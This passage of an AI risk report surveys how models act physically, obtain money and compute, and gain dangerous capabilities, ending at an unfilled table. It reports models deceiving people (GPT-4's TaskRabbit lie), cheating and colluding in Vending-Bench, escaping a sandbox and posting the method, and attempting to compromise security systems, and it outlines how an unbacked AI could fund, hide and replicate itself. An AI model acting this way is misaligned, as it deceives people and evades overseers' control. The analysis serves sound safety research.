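In *MESA* (2026), three of the company's earlier models completed only 0.23% to 1.77% of the intermediate steps in a simulation they had not trained on. They had learned from real robots, so the simulation itself may have caused some of the failures. Small changes in the real world also affect performance. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such models usually perform worse with a new camera angle or starting position than with new lighting. Moving a robot to another room can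 change both the camera angle and the starting position.

General language models offer another way to control robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control two simulated robot arms without any robot-specific training for the test. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the position of each arm, then specified where the arms should go next. Conventional software calculated the joint movements.

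Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts across 42 tasks, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the test's public ranking, the best of which scored 19.3%. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.9% with the same controls. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because only they received a written description of each task and how it was scored. The table shows how differently Astra and the specialised models performed on individual tasks.

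| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Aligning blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Stacking blocks as instructed | 40% | 2.7% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Inserting tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra did best on tasks that required it to understand an instruction but not to carry it out precisely. The tasks it almost always failed included pouring liquid and inserting tubes, the two most like laboratory bench work. In a tile game, it recognised the right tile to play but didn't complete the task in any of its 50 attempts.

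Astra could sometimes correct its own movements. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues shifted each movement by a random distance, averaging 10 centimetres, in eight pick-up tasks that Astra normally solved. It still succeeded in three. When they reversed the directions of its controls without telling it, it succeeded in four, and in one of these it wrote that it had confused forwards and backwards. The general skill of correcting mistakes therefore carries over to robots to some extent, but it doesn't provide the precision that many tasks need.

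Zhang and colleagues stopped the official test on real robots early because Astra kept ordering unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. An agent can retry freely in a simulation, but in a laboratory it may break the only machine available or spill the sample. Speed is another obstacle. GPT-6.1-Sol, another OpenAI model, typically took 13 times as long to respond in MESA as the simulated robot took to move.

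Results also depend heavily on how the model controls the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of robot bodies through interfaces ranging from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that the models in that study finished at most 5.5% of the tasks in a set called LIBERO-40. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a general-purpose agent scored 88.2% on LIBERO tasks after one round of human feedback. The paper limits its conclusion to tasks that mostly involve planning, and the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

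AI systems can act in the physical world by writing software for robots. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 helped Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise do more with a robot dog than a team without Claude. In 2026 the company had Claude Opus 4.7 do the work alone. According to Benzinga, Opus 4.7 was at least ten times faster on every step that at least one of the human teams had completed. It still struggled with the part that required precise control, guiding a beach ball back to the starting area.

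### What happened in the TaskRabbit test

The best-known story of an AI system hiring a person comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In the popular version, GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, so it hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it and lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot. Vice quoted a summary of the test that ended with the worker providing the answer.

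ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller record from the team that ran the test, shows that humans helped much more. The testers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it, and was forgiving when its commands were ambiguous.

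The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 faced a puzzle when it tried to log in. It planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a reasoning step they wrote themselves, which pointed out that the worker could solve such puzzles. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help.

GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it reasoned that it should hide that it was and make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker kept helping, but the puzzle expired before GPT-4 could submit the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

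GPT-4, a model from 2023, could therefore brief a stranger and deceive them when they challenged it. But the test is no evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring anyone or could have done it alone. Later models need less help, as Claude Opus 4.8 showed when it deceived the online doctor.

### Websites where agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets software search for workers, book them and advertise jobs. The founder's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* claims 500,000 users within two weeks but $20,000 in monthly revenue, or about four cents per user. By July, the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

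There was much less work than these numbers suggest. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, since one listing can recruit hundreds of people. Very few of these places were filled, though the study's figures are inconsistent, ranging from 0.8% to about 2.4%. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the advertiser never accepted the application or paid.

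About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software. Some accounts posted several jobs less than a minute apart, which suggests automation. But a person can use these channels, and an AI agent can use the ordinary website, so the study can't show how many listings an agent decided to post. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that both people and agents write the requests, and that some requests appear to be nonsense meant to feed the hype.

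Some jobs were plainly suspicious, such as opening email accounts in bulk or impersonating someone in job interviews. The median price across all listings was $25 per worker. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple filtering rules, which flagged 52 listings with one false alarm. They developed the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) raises the harder problem of getting filters to recognise harmful combinations of jobs that look innocent separately.

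YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied a later and larger sample, collected on 31 May. Of 779 listings for actual tasks, 378 required physical action, and the advertisers had already cancelled 404. Only 72 carried a label connecting the advertiser to an agent or bot, and these came from 20 display names. Three-quarters of the 72 required physical action, compared with 45% of listings labelled as human. Agents may be hiring people for what they can't do themselves, but the labels are unreliable and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

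Two rival sites had only one listing between them, so it is hard to tell whether demand from agents is low in general or whether RentAHuman attracted more publicity than business. Agents can also hire through ordinary freelance sites, which neither study covered.

### Physical action in OpenAI's safety rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who are trying to create a known threat. At this threshold, a person still does the physical work.

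A model reaches the upper threshold, called Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new type of threat. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

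The second condition depends on equipment as well as the model. Better laboratory automation could let an existing model meet it without further training. The Ginkgo project didn't come close to completing this kind of cycle. It used a harmless protein, and people prepared materials, wrote the machine instructions and solved practical problems.

Read literally, the second condition also excludes a model that directs hired technicians who don't know the purpose of their work, because people would still be intervening. Such a model might meet one of the other conditions, but neither mentions hiring people. If cheap labour can fill the gaps in automation, a threshold based on the absence of people could be reached too late.

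### One skill or three?

An AI system can act in the physical world through robots, automated laboratories or people, but success with one route is weak evidence of success with the others. GPT-5 could design valid experiments for a cloud laboratory, while the later GPT-5.5 failed more than 99% of its attempts to control robot arms. GPT-4 had already given instructions to a worker and deceived him. Planning, reading results and correcting mistakes help with all three routes, but software tasks also need these general skills. The other requirements are specific to each route. Robots need precise control of movement, laboratories need instructions that their machines can execute, and people need a reason to cooperate.

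The routes can also replace one another. Suppose a task needs only one of them to work, and the chances of success are 30% for a laboratory, 5% for a robot and 50% for a hired person. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%. Without the robot, the chance would still be 65%. Weak robots therefore provide little protection when someone can be hired to do the same job.

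How far human helpers remove the physical bottleneck depends on the hazard. Better robots would change little for cyberattacks, which seldom need physical action, or for fraud. Fraud sometimes needs someone to collect a parcel or open an account, but criminals have long been able to recruit people for that.

In biology, willing workers are much easier to find than skilled ones. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference in the trial with 153 novices, so hiring an untrained person and sending them instructions may not be enough. A trained technician could do more but would also be more likely to recognise a dangerous request. Cloud laboratories can supply some of the missing skill if their machines can do the work and it passes their checks.

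An AI system acting against its operators could hire people for occasional jobs if it had money, but each of them could refuse, ask questions or report it. Computers and power supplies need continual maintenance, so a system that had to keep running without human cooperation would eventually need capable robots. The limited abilities of current robots constrain that hazard, but do little to prevent a single purchase or delivery.

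## Can AI systems obtain money, accounts and computing power?

Hiring people, renting laboratory time and running a large model all cost money, and spending it usually requires an account in someone's name. By autumn 2026 the best model could turn $500 into about $15,500 in a simulated business, but most real businesses run by AI systems were losing money. Human attackers seldom need an AI to fund them, but an AI system with no human backer would have to fund itself. The exception would be if it stole computing power or ran on computers that someone else was already paying for.

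### Earning, receiving and stealing

An AI system can earn money by selling something, receive it from a user or sponsor, or steal it. It can get computing power by renting a server, using one with the owner's permission, or breaking into one.

Resources play a different part in each hazard. A cyberattack needs servers, and a biological project needs materials, equipment and staff. The aim of fraud is money, so skill at getting money out of people is itself the hazard. An AI system that runs without a sponsor needs constant computing power and stops if the bill isn't paid. In explaining why it let a model run a shop, Anthropic says that criminals could use such a model to finance their activities, and that more autonomous AI systems may one day have reasons to acquire resources without oversight.

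### RepliBench

AISI released RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. It has 20 tasks in four groups:

- obtaining the model's weights, the trained parameters that make up a copy of it;
- obtaining computing power and the money to pay for it;
- getting a copy to run on the new computers;
- keeping the copy running there.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the tasks over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get copies of themselves running on other computers and to keep access to those computers.

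One RepliBench task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. Bengio and colleagues listed similar checks for renting computing power among the weaknesses they recorded.

If a 60% score on separate tasks meant a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, a model would complete the whole chain only 13% of the time. Models are weaker at the later stages, which would lower that figure, though repeated attempts could raise it. AISI thought 2025 models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection, and it had seen no model try to replicate unprompted. An open-weight model would have an easier start, because anyone can download its weights.

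These scores probably understate what current models can do, because keeping a copy running is a long task and models have become much better at long software tasks since summer 2025. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of an isolated test environment. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both tests concern gaining access without permission, so they don't show whether models have improved at paying for a server or passing an identity check.

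### An AI shopkeeper

Project Vend is the longest-running public trial of whether a model can earn money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claude announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

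The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as manager helped less. It reduced discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for leniency eight times as often as it refused them.

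People had redesigned the shop's tools and instructions between the phases, and a human still had to approve every purchase. An AI system without a backer would have to make these improvements itself.

An AI system would also have to keep its money when people tried to take it. Anthropic's staff persuaded the AI shopkeeper that they had elected a colleague as chief executive, and nearly got it to sign an onion contract that US law forbids. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI-run machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

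### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the trial. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees. Some suppliers cheat, some deliveries never arrive and some customers demand refunds. The model starts with $500, and its score is its final balance.

The table combines February 2026 scores reported by Futurism with later scores from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each score is an average of five or six runs.

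| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, four times the best model's balance. GPT-6 Astra's gain averages about $1.71 an hour over the year. A system funded by one such business would have to cost less than that to run. It could run many businesses at once, but each would need its own customers.

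Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the research paper about it. It thought a supplier's closure was a trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore be due more to its suspicion than to poor business sense.

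Some of the money behind the high scores came from cheating. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real supplier might sue or stop delivering, so a model that earns money this way in a simulation might not stay in business for a year outside it.

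More capable models don't always cheat more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) judged Claude Opus 4.8 better behaved than its predecessors, but found that Claude Fable 5's behaviour was closer to theirs again. Although the models were only running a shop, several used deception that would have counted as fraud if the suppliers had been real.

### Real customers

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how Project Vend grew into AI-run shops and cafés within a year. These businesses have done badly. Slashdot's summary of a visit to the San Francisco shop in September 2026 describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm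 café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AI models think up their own businesses and run them with real money. As of early December 2026, eight of the online shops it listed had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142.

The most likely reason for the gap between simulated and real results is that a simulation supplies customers as long as the stock and prices are reasonable, while a real business has to find them. But many new businesses run by people also lose money at first, and the online shops may not have been open long. The trials don't cover what models do best, either. An agent that sold programming work might earn far more than one that sells snacks, if it could find clients and get paid.

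### Simulated theft

An AI system that steals money doesn't need customers. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study of how much cryptocurrency AI agents could take from smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that hold and transfer funds automatically. The study used only simulated copies, so no real money moved.

One part of the study used 34 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of them, with up to $4.6 million in simulated funds at risk. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so the total is a poor guide to the value of a typical success.

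The other part gives better evidence about profit. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the profit would have been $218. Models have since become more capable, so that figure is probably out of date.

Even that sum might have been hard to collect. Other people found both flaws independently. An attacker took about $1,000 through one four days after the agent discovered it, and a volunteer rescued the money that the other had exposed. The agents also began each simulation with a million units of cryptocurrency. The study therefore measures value at risk, and doesn't show that a system with no money could have taken it.

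### Who is the customer when an agent pays?

Most agents that spend money today got it from a user. Payment companies have been building systems to handle this kind of spending. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) counts four major standards that appeared within a year: x402, AP2, ACP and MPP. ACP, from Stripe and OpenAI, lets people buy things inside ChatGPT.

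tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes how AP2, which Google launched with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in late 2025, divides a purchase into three signed records called mandates. If a user wants two concert tickets for under $200, the intent mandate records the request and the limit. The cart mandate lists the tickets the agent has picked, and the payment mandate authorises the charge. Together they let a bank or shop trace a payment back to what the user asked for. A later version also covers purchases made when no human is present, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026).

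Software can't own a bank account or sign a contract in its own right, so the legal customer is still the person or company behind the agent. It is less clear who should pay for an agent's mistake. According to the official description of AP2, existing payment systems assume a human starts each payment, which makes it hard to verify an agent's authority or assign liability. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, makes a similar point about financial and consumer protection law. Bank of England staff have asked whether a central authority should require agents to have a verified identity, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). The alternative is to let the card networks decide privately.

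### What identity checks stop

"Know your customer" rules require banks and some other businesses to verify who is opening an account. These rules are an obstacle for an AI system trying to open an account for itself, because it has no identity documents and would have to use someone else's or forge them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* raises the question of whose check applies when an agent acts autonomously.

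These checks do much less against an agent working through an existing account. Anyone who connects Dots or Muse to a bank card has already passed the check, so the agent doesn't have to. A signed spending limit may restrain the agent if it goes wrong or a scammer manipulates it, but offers no protection when the user is the criminal.

An AI system could also steal an account or pay someone to open one. It could use cryptocurrency instead, since a program can create a wallet without proving anyone's identity. However, the wallet's owner often faces an identity check when exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money or renting a large amount of computing power.

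Users are giving agents more direct control over money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an agent carry out transactions as well as read data.

### Does a lack of money hold anyone back?

Money is usually a weak bottleneck for human attackers. Many criminals could afford the $3,476 it cost to search 2,849 contracts, and a state can spend far more. A model that earns money would add little to what such groups already have. It could matter more to a poor attacker, who might not otherwise be able to afford long runs of an expensive model. In biology, money also can't buy everything, because DNA suppliers screen both their customers and their orders.

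Having to earn money is a strong bottleneck for an AI system acting on its own, since the real businesses show how hard earning still is. But such a system might not need to earn. It might hide its activity among the jobs on its developer's computers, and the developer would unknowingly pay for it. It might also find a person willing to support it, or deceive someone into doing so.

An AI system could also get computing power by breaking into other people's servers. AISI has found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, so better hacking skills could partly make up for a lack of money. If so, progress in cyberattack would also make loss of control more likely. But a large model needs specialised processors that few small companies own, and the owners would probably notice someone else using them.

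Money would also not remove the weakness that RepliBench found at the last stage. A cloud provider can close even a well-funded account, and to keep running, the system would need another account ready under a different name.

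## Have dangerous capabilities in different fields risen together?

Dangerous capabilities have improved in every field that AISI tests, but they haven't all jumped at the same time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, while its gains in biology were modest. This could happen if a shared skill was the only one still missing for cyberattacks but one of several still missing in biology, or if separate skills were improving at different speeds.

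### One dimension behind many test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the same approach to AI, with 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. The AI equivalent is a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests.

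Researchers usually look for this factor with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* isn't negative, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

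(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For ten unrelated tests the share is 10%. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.68, it is 71%.

The second case is close to what researchers find. Epoch AI measured a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that three components account for about 97% of the variation in a set of standard benchmarks. The first is a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. The result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks the researchers choose. High scores on standard benchmarks also don't establish that a model can carry out a hazardous task.

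Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compares the components of real benchmark scores with those of random data of the same shape. Only the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce. The second was borderline. It seemed to describe models that are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, and Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. If the second component is real, a model's overall score is an imperfect guide to the skills examined here, because several of them are agentic.

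A general factor is a pattern in test scores that can have more than one cause. Many tests may draw on the same ability, or developers may be using more computing power and better data to improve every ability at once. Dangerous capabilities would tend to rise together in either case, but only in the first would they depend on the same missing skill.

### Scores that rise over time correlate anyway

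Two unrelated abilities will look closely linked if both improve every year. Suppose developers release models evenly over three years, and average scores in two fields each rise by 20 points a year. Each model's scores typically differ from the trend by 5 points, and the difference in one field is unrelated to the difference in the other. The two sets of scores will still have a correlation of about 0.92 across all the models, but only about 0.08 among models released in the same three months.

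Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A better test is whether a model that is unusually good in one field for its release date, such as cyberattacks, is also unusually good in another, such as biology.

Subtracting the trend also subtracts the effect of any shared skill that improved steadily, so this test can detect a shared skill only when that skill improves in jumps. There are also few leading models each year, and developers don't run the same evaluations on all of them.

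### Progress by field in the AISI tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is one of the broader comparisons between fields, drawing on tests of more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. It covers models released up to October 2025.

| Field | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the expert score in 2022 | About 60% above it in 2025 |
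| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% success in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% success in mid-2025 |

All three rose a long way, as we would expect if a general factor underlies them. However, models passed human experts at different times. They overtook people with biology doctorates on open-ended questions in early 2024 and first wrote workable laboratory protocols late that year. The first model to complete an expert-level cyber task came in 2025. The biology experts averaged only 38% on deliberately difficult questions, so overtaking them may have been easier than matching a professional hacker on a practical task.

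Results also differed within biology. Non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. But in a study of 153 novices working in a real laboratory, similar models made no significant difference.

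Plasmid design falls between writing about biology and doing it. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, and designing one means producing a text file with the right sequence. AISI found that models could retrieve the pieces of a sequence from online databases even when the instructions didn't name them. But the models struggled to complete a whole design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

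This task requires no hands-on lab work, so poor manual skill can't explain the failure. The models could do individual parts but failed to produce a correct whole, much like models that got halfway through a simulated network attack. This is some of the better evidence that one missing ability held back work in two hazard domains. It would be stronger if AISI had shown that the same models later improved at both, and the models may instead have lacked some specific knowledge of how the pieces fit.

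AISI also reports that models can complete increasingly long cyber tasks. In early 2023, models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same success rate on tasks that take a person over an hour. Citing METR, AISI says this is a broad trend that extends to mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming.

Fields can improve at the same rate but reach dangerous levels at different times because they start from different points. The fields that AISI names from METR's comparison all involve work on a computer, so progress in them is weak evidence about progress in laboratory biology or long-running frauds.

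### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview allows a better test because it departed sharply from the trend. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it limited access to organisations that would use it to secure important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model in cybersecurity skills, and that these had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A shared bottleneck skill would produce dangerous capabilities in almost exactly this way.

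Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that almost every success used the same two flaws, so the number overstates the breadth of the model's skill. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across the two versions of the test, it used four different flaws to run its own code, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably.

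Broader tests gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. Mythos Preview built a working attack from the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. On ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in a browser engine and leaves the standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same tools.

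Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos Preview's jump in cyber capabilities with the industry trend. Its index combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns security flaws into attacks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both scored near the maximum.

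Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, software that has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Even within cyberattack, the evidence for a jump is strong for one skill but unclear for a closely related one.

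### Did general ability jump by the same amount?

If general improvements caused the cyber jump, the model's general scores should also have moved ahead of trend. Anthropic measures this with its own version of the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In a simple form of the method, a model with ability *C* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

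on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A statistical fit then finds the values that best match all the known scores. Because each model needs only some of the benchmarks, the index can compare models that took different tests.

Anthropic's index had risen along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated that the index then rose 4.3 times as fast if the new trend starts from Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, or 1.86 times as fast if it starts from Opus 4.5, released more than four months before. At those rates, Mythos Preview would be roughly four to seven months ahead of the old trend.

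The estimate is close to Epoch AI's seven months for cyberattack, which supports Anthropic's explanation, but the comparison is rough. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the result depends on which ones Anthropic includes. If coding or cybersecurity tests make up much of the index, the two estimates agree partly because they measure the same skills. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line, so the jump was at first limited to one unusually strong model.

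Moonshot's attempt to keep cyber material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training also supports Anthropic's view, because the model kept most of its ability to attack software. But both cases show mainly that coding skill carries over to hacking. Coding is useful across computer work but much less useful in a virology laboratory, so a general improvement in coding can make a model better at hacking without improving every dangerous ability.

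### What the same model gained in biology

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in several fields, which makes it possible to compare the gains of one model over its predecessor.

| Field | Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Flaws turned into attacks, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| AI research | Insights rediscovered in an unpublished problem, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| AI research | Speed-up achieved in training a language model | 34 times | 52 times |
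| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Biology | Critical failures in a written virology protocol, out of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Biology | Two long virology tasks | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |

Mythos Preview did better in every row, but the biology gains were much smaller. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored slightly below the roughly 60% that xAI had reported for Grok 4, a 2025 model. On a test of DNA design, it did worse than Opus 4.6. People with biology doctorates also used it to help write plans for a catastrophic scenario, and expert graders thought these were about as good as plans written with earlier models.

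Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. More than a dozen experts probed the model, and their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it 3, and nobody gave it 4.

Biology may have advanced more than these results suggest, because the tests measure different things. ExploitGym counts complete successes, while the protocol trial counts remaining failures. An average of 6.6 failures across 18 requirements means that a protocol meets each requirement about 63% of the time, and an average of 4.3 means about 76%. If the requirements were independent, the chance of meeting all 18 would have risen from about 0.03% to 0.7%. A trial of 12 people would be too small to show that 27-fold gain. Under the same assumption, the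 average would have to fall to about 0.7 for half the protocols to be free of critical failures.

That calculation probably makes the progress look too large. Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than its successor Opus 4.6, although the people using Opus 4.5 had an extra day to finish. The groups had only 10 to 12 people, so much of the difference between models could be chance. Anthropic also stresses that there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

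Comparing the model's weaknesses across fields reveals more than comparing its scores. The biology experts found that Mythos Preview preferred overcomplicated plans, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. The outside testers who gave it the AI research problem reported that it judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little, and drew overconfident conclusions. XBOW, which tested its cyber skills, had also found its judgment mediocre.

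Good judgment may therefore be a bottleneck that several fields still share. It matters less in cyberattacks, where feedback is quick, than in biology, where a bad choice can waste weeks. If a later model became much better at choosing between plans, capabilities in biology and AI research might advance together, which they did not do in April 2026. However, the descriptions come from different people assessing different work, and what they all call judgment may be several skills.

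### Cyberattack and loss of control

The link between cyberattack and loss of control is more direct, because both can involve getting past computer security. During a test, an early version of Mythos Preview was instructed to escape from a restricted environment and did so. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but judged the risk from misalignment, though very low, to be higher than for earlier models.

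The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved both hazards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later test in which models could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did, although it is much better at cyberattack.

A model can become more capable while becoming less likely to misuse its abilities. Astra's good behaviour in the test is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened the model's training after the break-in and based the test on that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI did not anticipate.

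### Capability thresholds by date

The table lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's main decisions about dangerous capabilities from May 2025 to November 2026, followed by one outside assessment.

| Date | Company | Field | Decision |
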